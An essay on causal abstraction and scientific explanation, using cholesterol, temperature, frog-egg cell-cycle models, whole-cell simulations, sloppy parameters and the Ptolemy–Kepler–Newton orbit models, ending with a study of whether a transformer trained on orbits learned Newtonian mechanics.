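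In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) define a simple causal model as an abstraction of a detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. This must hold for every allowed intervention and every starting condition. They warn against adding variables together when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, as happens with total cholesterol.

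Few real models pass such a strict test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore defines a simple model's error as the largest mismatch between the two routes over all the allowed interventions and starting conditions. With the 70 to 90% diets, the simple model's error is 0.3 for each unit of cholesterol added. If HDL has no effect, the same diets change the risk by 1.4 to 1.8 per unit, and a model that predicts 1.6 has an error of 0.2.

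The worst case may be rare. Beckers and colleagues also define an average mismatch, which weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. If every share between 70 and 90% is equally likely, the average mismatch is 0.15. A doctor choosing a policy for a whole country might care about the average, but a patient on a 90% diet would want to know the worst case.

### Why the allowed interventions decide the verdict

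These verdicts on total cholesterol depend on which diets doctors may use, even though the biology is the same. If doctors use only diets with 80% LDL, the simple model is exact. If they may use any diet, the effect of an added unit of total cholesterol can be anywhere from −1 to +2. The best single estimate is then +0.5, which can be off by as much as 1.5 and can have the wrong sign.

For this reason, Beckers and Halpern make the list of allowed interventions part of a causal model. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33. Two advertisements can run, and each affects everyone in a group the same way. A simple model that records only the number of votes from each group works perfectly for running or withholding the advertisements, but it cannot represent persuading voter 3 alone.

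A short list of interventions can also make a bad model look good. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier, looser definition, two unrelated models could each count as a version of the other if the list was empty.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a subtler danger. Its cholesterol example has the same effects, +2 for LDL and −1 for HDL, and in its imaginary population the two vary independently and by equal amounts. In a survey, each extra unit of total cholesterol then goes with a rise of 0.5 in heart disease. But an experimenter who raises total cholesterol by one unit by adding LDL finds a rise of 2, which refutes the simple model even if she has never heard of LDL.

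A defender of the model could reply that she must have changed something besides total cholesterol, and that a proper intervention would have given 0.5. But if only actions with the predicted result count as proper interventions, no experiment can refute any model that fits the survey. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that several requirements on interventions, each of which looks reasonable, together lead to this circularity.

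The solution is to decide which actions count before seeing the results, and for reasons that do not come from the model. One proposal is to accept only the simplest way of making a change. If a study pays people to smoke for a week and they also take up vigorous exercise, it does not show what smoking does, because they could more simply have smoked without the exercise. A rule that allows only diets that doctors actually prescribe also meets these conditions, as long as nobody drops a diet from the list because of its results.

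### Why temperature is a better summary

Temperature also groups different states together, since a vast number of arrangements of fast and slow molecules have the same average energy. Beckers and colleagues imagine someone setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. We ignore this possibility when we turn up a thermostat, which is reasonable if the heater has a fan that circulates the air.

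Physics gives two further reasons. First, pressure doesn't depend on which molecules have the energy, as the derivation of the gas law showed. Second, molecules collide so often that the gas around any point quickly settles into the same mix of speeds, however the energy arrived. Blood has no comparable process that returns LDL and HDL to one fixed ratio.

Temperature also has limits as a summary variable. A spark plug ignites the fuel in a petrol engine by heating one small spot, while the average temperature in the cylinder barely changes. Beckers and colleagues point out that some interventions on temperature have no clear meaning, such as changing it in the ideal gas law while holding pressure and volume constant.

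### Proportionate causes or second best?

Woodward calls the details of a system conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no difference to the effect as long as the summary variable keeps the same value. Given the temperature, for example, the speeds of individual molecules are conditionally irrelevant to pressure. The split between LDL and HDL does not meet this condition, because it affects heart disease even when total cholesterol stays the same.

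In one version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. The risk is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.8 when it is high, and 0.3 when it is medium, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. But this version also includes a second disease that depends only on HDL. A patient with a medium total has a 0.9 chance of that disease if HDL is high and a 0.2 chance if LDL is high. So whether a variable is a good summary can depend on which effect is being considered.

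In this version, the two kinds of cholesterol balance only because of the numbers chosen. Standard methods for finding causes in data assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for the example. Temperature and pressure involve no such coincidence, because mechanics explains why the details don't matter.

Philosophers disagree about whether a summary that works can ever be a better explanation than a more detailed account. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet square. Yablo thought that the square's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. On his view, a good cause is proportionate to its effect, meaning that it contains enough detail to bring about the effect and no more.

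Franklin-Hall objects that this depends on which alternatives we consider. If the square can only be scarlet or cyan, "scarlet" matches the pecking perfectly too. That is true, but a variable with only those two values leaves open what the pigeon would do with a crimson square, a case that "red or not red" covers.

For cholesterol, the full detail is better than the summary. A person who knows LDL and HDL separately can work out the total, and can also answer questions that the total leaves open. But full detail is not always at least as good, because knowing more than the temperature of a gas may not help answer any further question about its pressure. A list of every molecule's speed has the same gap as the computer Michael Fisher imagined. It gives the correct pressure without showing that swapping speeds between molecules would leave the pressure unchanged. Someone who knows the temperature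 and why it is enough already knows this.

### Finding a summary and measuring its error

The definitions compare two existing models. But scientists usually have neither the correct detailed model nor a good list of summary variables, so they have to find those variables in data.

Beckers and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Krzysztof Chalupka and others, which used data on wind speeds and sea-surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka's team looked for a few broad wind patterns, each of which would have the same effect on the sea whatever individual winds made it up. One of the resulting sea states matched El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, though the simple model's predictions were only approximate.

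Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, train neural networks to build the simple model from limited data, given some knowledge of what causes what. One of their examples is a study of restaurant meals and body mass. It is tempting to replace carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Calories are then a safe summary only if 36 grams of fat affect body mass as much as 81 grams of carbohydrate, since both contain 324 calories. (Other researchers use causal abstraction in the opposite direction, to test simple descriptions of what a trained neural network computes.)

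Modellers also tend to simplify in stages, and the total error can be much larger than the sum of the errors at each stage. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, imagine a room with two air conditioners. Deleting the influence of one from the model causes an error of 0.22 on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Deleting the other from the simplified model causes a further error of 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52. With both machines at their highest setting, the original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest mark on the scale, and the final model gives 0.01%.

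Rischel and Weichwald therefore propose a measure for which the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each stage. On that measure the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. They also object that Beckers and colleagues require someone to decide how much each summary variable matters before measuring the error. That is a problem if nobody knows what the model is for, but a doctor who wants to prevent heart attacks can reasonably count an error in predicted risk as more serious than one in predicted cholesterol.

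### Is every variable ambiguous?

If total cholesterol is a bad variable because people can change it in different ways, most variables may be bad. *Phenomenological Causality*, a 2022 paper on what makes a variable causal, argues that variables in everyday life can normally be changed in different ways, and that even the direction of cause and effect can depend on which actions are available. Suppose *X*₁ influences *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ influences *X*₂, but a researcher records only *X*, the average of the *X*s, and *Y*, the average of the *Y*s. Someone who can change only *X*₁ will find that *X* affects *Y*, while someone who can change only *Y*₂ will find that *Y* affects *X*.

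*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) uses the cholesterol example to discuss models of the brain. Total cholesterol may be too coarse a variable, but it is hard to imagine using a causal model of all 86 billion neurons, so neuroscientists have to group them somehow.

The objection shows that ambiguity is widespread, but not that it is equally bad everywhere. LDL cholesterol is also a summary, because it adds up the cholesterol in different kinds of particles. Researchers can check how much the differences matter by lowering LDL cholesterol in several ways and comparing the results. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell 2026), Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, says that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced heart disease. In his view the benefit depends on the size of the fall, at about 22% for every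 38 milligrams per decilitre. If so, the method makes little difference, and LDL cholesterol is close to an exact summary for predicting the effect on heart disease. The niacin trials fit less well, since LDL cholesterol fell without any benefit to the patients. The fall may have been too small for a benefit to show up, or niacin may have done harm in some other way.

A trial reported in November 2026 suggests that the timing of an intervention can matter as well as the method. Genetic studies strongly suggest that high levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, cause heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% on average in a trial of more than 8,300 people with heart disease, but did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and related events. Ray still believes that the particle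 is a cause, and suggests that lowering it may work only in people who do not yet have heart disease, or only over a longer period. A gene keeps the level low from birth, whereas the drug lowers it for a few years in people who are already ill, so "lowering lipoprotein(a)" may be two interventions with different effects.

Regulators already rely on LDL cholesterol as a summary. In July 2026 they approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers it by more than half, before any trial had shown whether the pill prevents heart attacks.

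## The living cell: does more detail bring more understanding?

Total cholesterol is a poor summary because its two main parts affect the heart differently. Biologists who study cell division have a better kind of summary, a single measured curve that replaces a group of interacting molecules. Other biologists have instead simulated an entire bacterium, gene by gene. They disagree about how much a model on that scale explains.

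### The clock in a frog's egg

After fertilization, the egg of the frog *Xenopus laevis* goes through 12 rapid rounds of division, alternating between copying its DNA and dividing without the pauses and checks of ordinary cells. A chemical clock times the divisions. The egg makes a protein called cyclin B at a steady rate, and cyclin B activates the enzyme Cdk1 by binding to it. When enough Cdk1 is active, the cell starts to divide. Active Cdk1 also turns on a group of proteins called the anaphase-promoting complex (APC/C), which destroys cyclin B. Cdk1 activity then falls, APC/C turns off, and cyclin B builds up again.

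A loop like this doesn't have to oscillate. De Boeck, Rombouts and Gelens (2021), in *A modular approach for modeling the cell cycle*, show that if each level of Cdk1 activity corresponds to just one level of APC/C activity, a simple model settles where destruction balances production. It can oscillate if APC/C behaves like a thermostat, turning on at a high level of Cdk1 and off only at a much lower one. Biologists call this a bistable switch, because between the two thresholds it can be either on or off. (A long enough delay between Cdk1 and APC/C also makes the model oscillate.)

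Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compare two models of this clock in *Simulating is not always understanding*. The detailed one builds the switch from its molecules. Cdk1 activates the protein Greatwall, which acts through another protein, ENSA, to block the enzyme PP2A. When PP2A is active, it turns Greatwall off and undoes Cdk1's effect on APC/C. Greatwall and PP2A therefore suppress each other, and whichever is dominant tends to stay dominant. This model has five variables and 13 free parameters, numbers that researchers must estimate from data.

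The reduced model leaves out Greatwall, ENSA and PP2A, and uses the switch's measured response instead. Its two variables are the amount of active Cdk1, *x*, and the active fraction of APC/C, *y*:

*x*′ = *s* − *dxy*

*y*′ = (*R* − *y*)/ε

Here *s* is the rate at which the egg makes cyclin, *d* sets how fast APC/C destroys it, and ε is the time the switch takes to respond. *R* is the measured response to the current values of *x* and *y*, so only *s*, *d* and ε are free parameters.

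We can work out the period by hand if we make the switch instant and either fully on or fully off. Suppose that it turns on when *x* reaches 40 units and off when *x* falls to 20. While APC/C is off, *x* climbs at the rate *s*. While it is on, *x* falls at the rate *dx* − *s*. The period is therefore

*T* = 20/*s* + (1/*d*) ln[(40*d* − *s*)/(20*d* − *s*)]

With *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.0725 per minute, *x* takes 20 minutes to rise and 20 to fall. In the formula, the clock stops if *s* is more than 20*d* (here 1.45), because production then keeps *x* above the lower threshold and APC/C never switches off. De Boeck and colleagues' full equations also stop oscillating when production is too fast or too slow compared with destruction.

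The reduced model therefore explains why the egg has a rhythm and what would change it, but it assumes the switch without explaining it. The reduced model also does not include Greatwall, so predicting what would happen without Greatwall requires the detailed model. Tyson and Novák (2015) report in *Models in biology* that when biologists removed Greatwall or ENSA from frog egg extracts, the nuclei copied their DNA but could not divide.

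### What a 40-minute period fixes

Both models produce very similar oscillations, so we can't tell which is right from a good match to the rhythm. Gelens and colleagues asked what the rates of cyclin production and destruction can be if the period is 39 to 41 minutes. For the detailed model, they drew 5,000 random sets of values for the reactions inside the switch. A wide range of production and destruction rates could then give the right period, because changes inside the switch compensated for differences in those rates. The range was narrower in the reduced model.

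In the formula above, halving both thresholds, to 20 and 10, and halving production leaves the period unchanged. So a researcher who doesn't know the thresholds learns almost nothing about production from the period alone. Knowing them helps, but the period still doesn't determine both rates. With thresholds of 40 and 20, a production rate of 1.2 and a destruction rate of 0.0757 also give a period of 40 minutes.

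Gelens and colleagues argue that the parameters of simpler models are not inherently easier to pin down, because further measurements could constrain the detailed model too. The reduced model has an advantage only because researchers have measured the whole switch but have not measured all of its parts equally well.

### Simulating a whole cell

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. The team divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA copying, and modelled each with the kind of mathematics that suited it. For every simulated second, the program runs all 28 sub-models on the current state of the cell and then updates that state, until the cell divides. The model has more than 1,900 parameters, which the team gathered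 from over 900 publications.

Karr and colleagues first checked that 128 simulated cells matched the data they had used to build the model, including the time the bacteria take to double. They then compared the model with data they had not used. The model correctly predicted more than 100 times as much flow of material through the main sugar-burning pathway as through two others. Its predicted concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of most measurements, although the measurements came from a different bacterium, *E. coli*.

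The simulations also led to an explanation that nobody had put into the model. The time a cell took to begin copying its DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell, and the time it then took to finish copying varied by 39%, but the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. The team traced this regularity to metabolism. A cell that starts copying late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster. This is a good example of what researchers can learn from a detailed simulation, but the explanation involves only a few parts of the model, which the team had to identify after seeing the pattern.

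Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, added space to the simulation, tracking where the cell's components are as well as how many there are. They modeled JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. The model covers metabolism, the production of RNA and proteins, the copying and separation of the chromosome, the growth of the membrane and the final division. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days of computing. The model averages over the motions of atoms instead of following each atom.

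On average, the length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched measured numbers of ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), the lifetimes of its RNA messages, and the ratio of DNA near the point where copying starts to DNA near the point where it ends. Some of this agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the team used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, and used measurements of DNA copying and division both to guide and to test the simulations.

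Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, says the main gain is being able to study many processes in the same cell at once, for example to see how the supply of DNA's building blocks relates to DNA copying and ribosome production. She compares this to having "the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously". The model also predicts how unequally a dividing cell shares its contents between its daughters. An earlier conference abstract on the same cell, *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell*, says that a small set of equations can describe the hydrogen atom but not a cell. That is plausible for everything a cell does, but the frog-egg models show that a small set can describe one thing a cell does.

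Gelens and colleagues value these simulations for combining data and exposing gaps in it, but doubt that they have explained much yet, since few researchers have studied why the simulations behave as they do. One reason is the computing time required. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, which describes a contest to estimate parameters of the *Mycoplasma* model, reports that one simulation takes about a day on one processor core. Changing each of 1,900 parameters once would take a 128-core cluster like the one Karr's team used about 15 days, and changing every pair would take 39 years. A laptop could try 8,000 combinations of the reduced frog-egg model's three parameters in minutes.

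The number of objects in a model matters less. Gelens and colleagues point to simulations of the protein filaments that give a cell its shape, in which hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins follow a few rules. Researchers can often measure the parameters of those rules on single molecules. They can also use such a model to ask, for instance, whether filaments need motor proteins to link them into star-shaped clusters or whether passive links are enough.

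### Stiff and sloppy combinations

A parameter is identifiable if suitable data could fix its value. Parameters can be unidentifiable, but more often the data tightly constrain some combinations of parameters, called stiff, and barely constrain others, called sloppy.

Suppose a sample contains one unit each of two radioactive substances, with decay rates *a* and *b*, and a detector measures the total amount left:

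*N*(*t*) = e^(−*at*) + e^(−*bt*)

Start with both rates equal to 1 and compare two small changes:

| Rates (*a*, *b*) | Total at *t* = 1 | Change in total | Left at *t* = 1 if the second substance is removed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.736 | | 0.368 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.739 | +0.5% | 0.333 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.666 | −9.5% | 0.333 |

Raising one rate and lowering the other barely changes the total, because the faster decay of one substance almost cancels the slower decay of the other. Raising both changes it 19 times as much. The sum *a* + *b* is therefore stiff and the difference *a* − *b* is sloppy. A detector with a 1% error could easily distinguish the third row from the first, but not the second from the first.

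Waiting longer helps, because at *t* = 5 the rates (1.1, 0.9) leave 12.8% more material than (1, 1). But less than 1% of the original material remains by then, so the detector has to be very sensitive. With perfect measurements at several times, a researcher could work out both rates, though not which substance has which. The model is therefore sloppy even though the data could, in principle, determine them. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) makes this point about biological models. One of its test cases is an early model of cell division with three variables and 13 parameters.

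In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues tested 17 published models, covering body clocks, metabolism, signals within cells and, in one case, cell division in frog-egg extracts. Each model had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. The researchers calculated how much each model's output changed when they changed its parameters in different combinations. All 17 were sloppy, meaning that the output was far more sensitive to some combinations than to others. In 16 of them, a change along the sloppiest combination had to be more than 1,000 times as large as one along the stiffest to have the same effect.

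Their main example is a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet it gave a precise prediction of how a protein called ERK would respond if a drug blocked one branch of the network. Making an equally precise prediction from direct measurements would have been much harder, because it depended on 24 of the parameters and researchers would have needed to know each to within 25%. If they knew 23 that well but knew an important one only to within a 1,000-fold range, the prediction could become useless.

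Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. Gelens and colleagues accept this for prediction, but they argue that when a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, a good fit to the data is weak evidence that the reactions those parameters describe work as the model assumes.

This is a good argument, though Gelens and colleagues oversimplify when they say that sloppiness helps with prediction, not causation. The ERK prediction was about an intervention, the blocking of one branch, and the earlier team confirmed some of the model's predictions of this kind by experiment. By Woodward's standard, a model that gets such predictions right has explained something. Problems arise with interventions whose effects depend on a sloppy combination. In the table, the first two rows differ by 0.5% in the total but by 9.5% in what is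 left after someone removes the second substance. In a biological example from Gutenkunst and colleagues, one pathway in a model, with its parameters adjusted, may reproduce the combined effect of two parallel pathways in the real cell. Such a model could fit all the data and still greatly overestimate the effect of a drug that blocks only one of the two.

### Why a few parameters can be enough

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, think sloppiness also explains why physicists can do so much with short theories. In one of their examples, particles hop along a row of sites. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays put or moves to one of the six nearest sites. After one step, we can estimate each parameter directly by counting the particles at each site.

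After many steps, most of this information is lost. The particles spread out in a bell curve that depends only on how many there are, how fast they drift and how fast they spread. Any lopsidedness in the single hops fades with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps the curve is a tenth as lopsided as a single hop. The diffusion equation works for so many substances because those three quantities are its parameters. We can predict how something diffuses in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule, but we can't work out that shape by watching the diffusion.

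Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in an Ising model with 13 parameters. The model was not sloppy when they used the positions of all the arrows. As they used fewer arrows, only two combinations of parameters kept their influence, the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, which are the same two that the renormalization group picks out. They conclude that whether a model is sloppy depends on what someone measures. Biological models are sloppy when researchers fit them to the combined behaviour of many reactions, but need not be if each experiment isolates one parameter.

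Physicists can often derive a simpler theory from a more detailed one by using the large gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the measurements. Biologists often have no such gap. They also can't use sloppiness to decide which reactions to delete because, as Gutenkunst and colleagues found, the stiff combinations tend to involve many parameters at once.

The frog egg is a fortunate case because the reactions inside the switch are much faster than the build-up of cyclin, so a fixed curve can stand in for them. De Boeck and colleagues tested this by slowing the switch's reactions in a detailed model. At about a seventeenth of their original speed, the detailed model no longer agreed well with the reduced one. When the reactions were slower still, the detailed model stopped oscillating, while the reduced one either kept oscillating or settled in a different state. Modellers therefore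 know what would make the reduced model fail, which they could not have learned from that model alone.

### Are more details better?

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend the view that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. Critics had objected that, on this view, every extra detail should improve an explanation. In a 2020 paper, Craver and Kaplan reply that only relevant details do, and that which details are relevant depends on the exact question. Once we know how the switch behaves, Greatwall adds little to an explanation of why the frog egg oscillates instead of settling down, but it explains most of why APC/C switches abruptly instead of responding gradually.

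This is compatible with most of what Gelens and colleagues say, and they cite the paper in support. But Craver and Kaplan think that details irrelevant to the question add nothing to an explanation, whereas Gelens and colleagues think such details can make it worse by hiding the cause. Gelens and colleagues are right if an explanation must be one that a person can follow, as de Regt requires of understanding. A whole-cell simulation contains details relevant to many questions, but anyone asking one of them has to find the relevant details among all the others.

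John Tyson and Béla Novák have modelled cell division for decades and make the best case for detail. They call the first models of the frog-egg clock, from 1991, "inaccurate and ineffectual", including Tyson's own. Their larger 1993 model included more of the known enzymes and predicted that Cdk1 itself has two thresholds, so that it takes more cyclin B to turn it on than to keep it on. Nobody had observed this yet, and two teams confirmed it ten years later. Biochemists who didn't know about the model later measured many of its reaction rates and got values close to its estimates. The match is better than the work on sloppiness might lead us to expect. One likely reason is that biochemists can isolate single steps in egg extracts, for instance by adding a fixed amount of cyclin that the extract can't destroy.

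Their account also contains some evidence for the other side. Tyson's small 1991 model already implied the two thresholds, so the prediction did not depend on the extra enzymes, though adding them gave the modellers the confidence to make it. Tyson and Novák also showed that, under reasonable conditions, the 1993 model reduces to two equations that still describe many features of division in frog eggs and yeast.

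Explaining the switch that controls APC/C required detail. In a series of models in *Time-keeping and decision-making in the cell cycle*, APC/C responds to Cdk1 without a bistable switch until the modellers add one reaction, in which PP2A turns Greatwall off. Experiments later confirmed both the reaction and the switch. No one could have found this reaction by studying the reduced model, because that model takes the response curve as given.

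The 1993 model had no such switch because it treated the enzyme that opposes Cdk1 as constant. It still matched the experiments on frog eggs because Tyson and Novák had adjusted the parameters of a time delay until APC/C turned on and off at the right moments. Later work showed that mammalian cells can enter division without the Greatwall switch. Tyson and Novák now think their model suits mammalian cells better than the frog eggs they designed it for.

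## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without the right law

The 1993 model of cell division matched the frog-egg experiments although it lacked the real switch. Astronomers likewise predicted the planets' positions for about 1,400 years with a model in which everything circles the Earth. Johannes Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses round the Sun, and Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with a law of force. All three models predict the planets' positions, but they differ greatly in the what-if questions they can be used to answer.

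### Circles on circles

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, modelled each planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. The Earth is a little off the centre of the larger circle. A point called the equant is the same distance from that centre on the opposite side, and the epicycle moves at a steady rate as seen from there. According to the essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, the system predicted positions to within a few degrees, and planetariums still use it.

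Ptolemy's system works because the direction in which we see Mars depends on two motions, its own and the Earth's. For Mars and the other outer planets, his large circle corresponds to the planet's orbit round the Sun, and the epicycle corresponds to the Earth's orbit. The off-centre circle and the equant also approximate the motion Kepler later described. Under Kepler's first law, each orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and under his second, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* credits the physicist Julian Barbour with the point that Ptolemy's construction matches both laws to first order in the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle.

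Mars's orbit has an eccentricity of 0.093, so the ellipse is only 0.4% narrower than it is long. Seen from the Sun, an off-centre circle with an equant puts Mars within about 9 arcminutes of its true direction, less than a third of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler gave up circles because a model of this kind disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes.

Ptolemy's observations fixed only the ratio between each planet's two circles, which for Mars was 60 to 39.5. If the smaller circle, the epicycle, is really the Earth's orbit, Mars must be 60/39.5, or 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which is the modern value. Nicolaus Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in 1543, could therefore place all the planets on one scale, although his predictions were no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Kepler needed that scale, which Ptolemy's system did not fix, to state his third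 law: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

### From Kepler's third law to a force

Newton's law of gravity follows from Kepler's third law in a few lines if the orbit is a circle. A planet at distance *r* from the Sun, with period *T*, travels at a speed *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. To stay on the circle it must keep accelerating towards the centre, at the rate

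*v*²/*r* = 4π²*r*/*T*²

Kepler's third law says that *T*² = *Cr*³, where *C* is the same for every planet. Putting this in gives

acceleration = 4π²/(*Cr*²)

Force is mass times acceleration, so the Sun's pull on each kilogram of a planet falls with the square of the distance. The proof for elliptical orbits is longer but gives the same law. Newton tested the law on the Moon, which is 60 Earth radii away. Its acceleration should be 1/60² of the 9.8 metres per second squared at Earth's surface, or 0.0027. The Moon's distance and period give the same figure, so one law covers both the Moon and a falling apple.

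Newton's law also explains the constant *C*, which Kepler had to take from observation. It equals 4π²/*GM*, where *M* is the mass of the Sun and *G* is the gravitational constant. Newton's law corrects Kepler's third law too, because it takes into account each planet's pull on the Sun. Jupiter's pull makes its period about 0.05% shorter than Kepler's law implies, or about two days in twelve years.

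| Question | Ptolemy | Kepler | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Mars appear next year? | Right to within a few degrees | Right to within a fraction of a degree | Right to within arcseconds |
| How long would a planet four times as far out as the Earth take to orbit? | No answer | 8 years | 8 years |
| What would the Earth do if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled? | No answer | No answer | Move on an ellipse that dips to a third of its present distance, with a year of 141 days |
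| What would the Earth do if the Sun lost half its mass? | No answer | No answer | Escape |

Woodward's theory of explanation clearly ranks the three models by how many questions they answer about what would happen if something changed. Accuracy puts them in the same order, but it is a poor guide to how much more one model explains than another. Kepler's and Newton's models differ by arcminutes in their predictions of Mars's position, but only Newton's can predict what a change to the Sun would do. Engineers face this kind of question when they fire a spacecraft's engine, and they need Newton's law to calculate the new orbit.

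### Newton's own error

Newton's theory is also only approximate. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 574 arcseconds a century. The pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of them, which leaves 43 that Newton's theory cannot explain. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, an orbit turns by an extra

6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

radians on every circuit, where *c* is the speed of light, *a* the average distance and *e* the eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds a circuit, and Mercury makes 415 circuits in a century, so the total is 43.

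The error is tiny, but the theory that corrects it, Einstein's, has no gravitational force. A planet follows the straightest available path through a spacetime that the Sun has curved. Newton's followers had two centuries of excellent predictions to support their belief in the force, but Einstein's theory, which nobody had yet thought of, would have agreed with the observations just as well. According to Smith's *Closing the Loop*, if successful predictions are the only evidence for a theory, Newton's followers seem to have been overvaluing their evidence all along.

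### Can a false theory give understanding?

If understanding requires truth, it is unclear what understanding Newton's theory gives us, since its central claim is false. *How false theories can yield genuine understanding* (De Regt and Gijsbers, 2017) replaces the requirement that a theory be true with the requirement that it be effective, meaning that it tends to produce correct predictions, practical applications and ideas for further research. Newton's theory clearly meets this requirement. So did the theory of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston does not exist, but the theory inspired experiments in which chemists isolated hydrogen and oxygen. Astrology and the idea that angels push the planets are not effective.

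Only scientific results count, not social success. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, quotes the reason given for this, an example about the Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko. Applying Lysenko's false theory of heredity brought far more social success than applying Darwin's theory, because the state imprisoned Darwin's followers, but it would be perverse to conclude that Lysenko's theory gave more understanding.

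Catherine Elgin reaches a similar view from the history of astronomy. Copernicus, Kepler and Newton each proposed a false theory, and each theory improved on the last, so she concludes that understanding can grow without being true. Ross replies that people learn truths along with a false theory, and that these truths account for the improvement. Someone who gave up myths for an Earth-centred system came to believe, correctly, that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits and that gods do not move them. He gives the example of two children who both believe, falsely, that humans descend from apes. One thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight, and the first child understands evolution better.

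Ross's reply works well for Newton. Planets accelerate towards the Sun at a rate that falls with the square of the distance, and doubling the Sun's mass would double the rate. Both statements are very nearly true in Einstein's theory too, and we can use them to answer the what-if questions in the table. De Regt and Gijsbers could answer that nobody would have found these truths without imagining a force. That is probably right, but it concerns how Newton came to understand the planets, and his understanding could still consist of the truths. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, notes that Kareem Khalifa, who ties understanding to approximate truth, uses the word "effectiveness" for what makes an idealization acceptable.

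The two sides do disagree about Ptolemy. Every two years or so, Mars seems to stop, move backwards for some weeks and then go forwards again. Ptolemy explained this by saying that an epicycle carries Mars backwards. His theory was effective for centuries, so de Regt and Gijsbers seem committed to saying that it gave astronomers some understanding of why this happens. A factivist would say that it only let them predict when it happens. Mars never turns back, and only appears to when the faster Earth overtakes it. The factivist's view is more convincing here, because Ptolemy's explanation gives the wrong answer to an obvious what-if question, namely whether Mars would still appear to turn back if we watched it from the Sun.

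### A network trained on orbits

Kepler's laws described planetary orbits before Newton's laws explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to predict orbits accurately also leads a neural network towards the force law. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of planetary positions, for a total of 20 billion tokens (items of data). They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters to predict the next item in each sequence.

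On solar systems it had not seen, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. R² makes any method look good here because planets move little between observations, so it is more informative to compare the network with a guess that the planet had not moved. The network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's, and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

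Vafa and colleagues used an "inductive bias probe", which tests how a network generalizes from a few examples, to find out what the network had learned besides positions. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses. The team made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points on different orbits, and used one simple formula per dataset to compute a number for each point from the state. They briefly trained a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and collected its predictions for other orbits. If the original network had learned to distinguish orbits by their state, every copy should have given nearly the same number to two planets in nearly the same state. But the copies often gave similar numbers to planets in very different states, and different numbers to planets in similar states.

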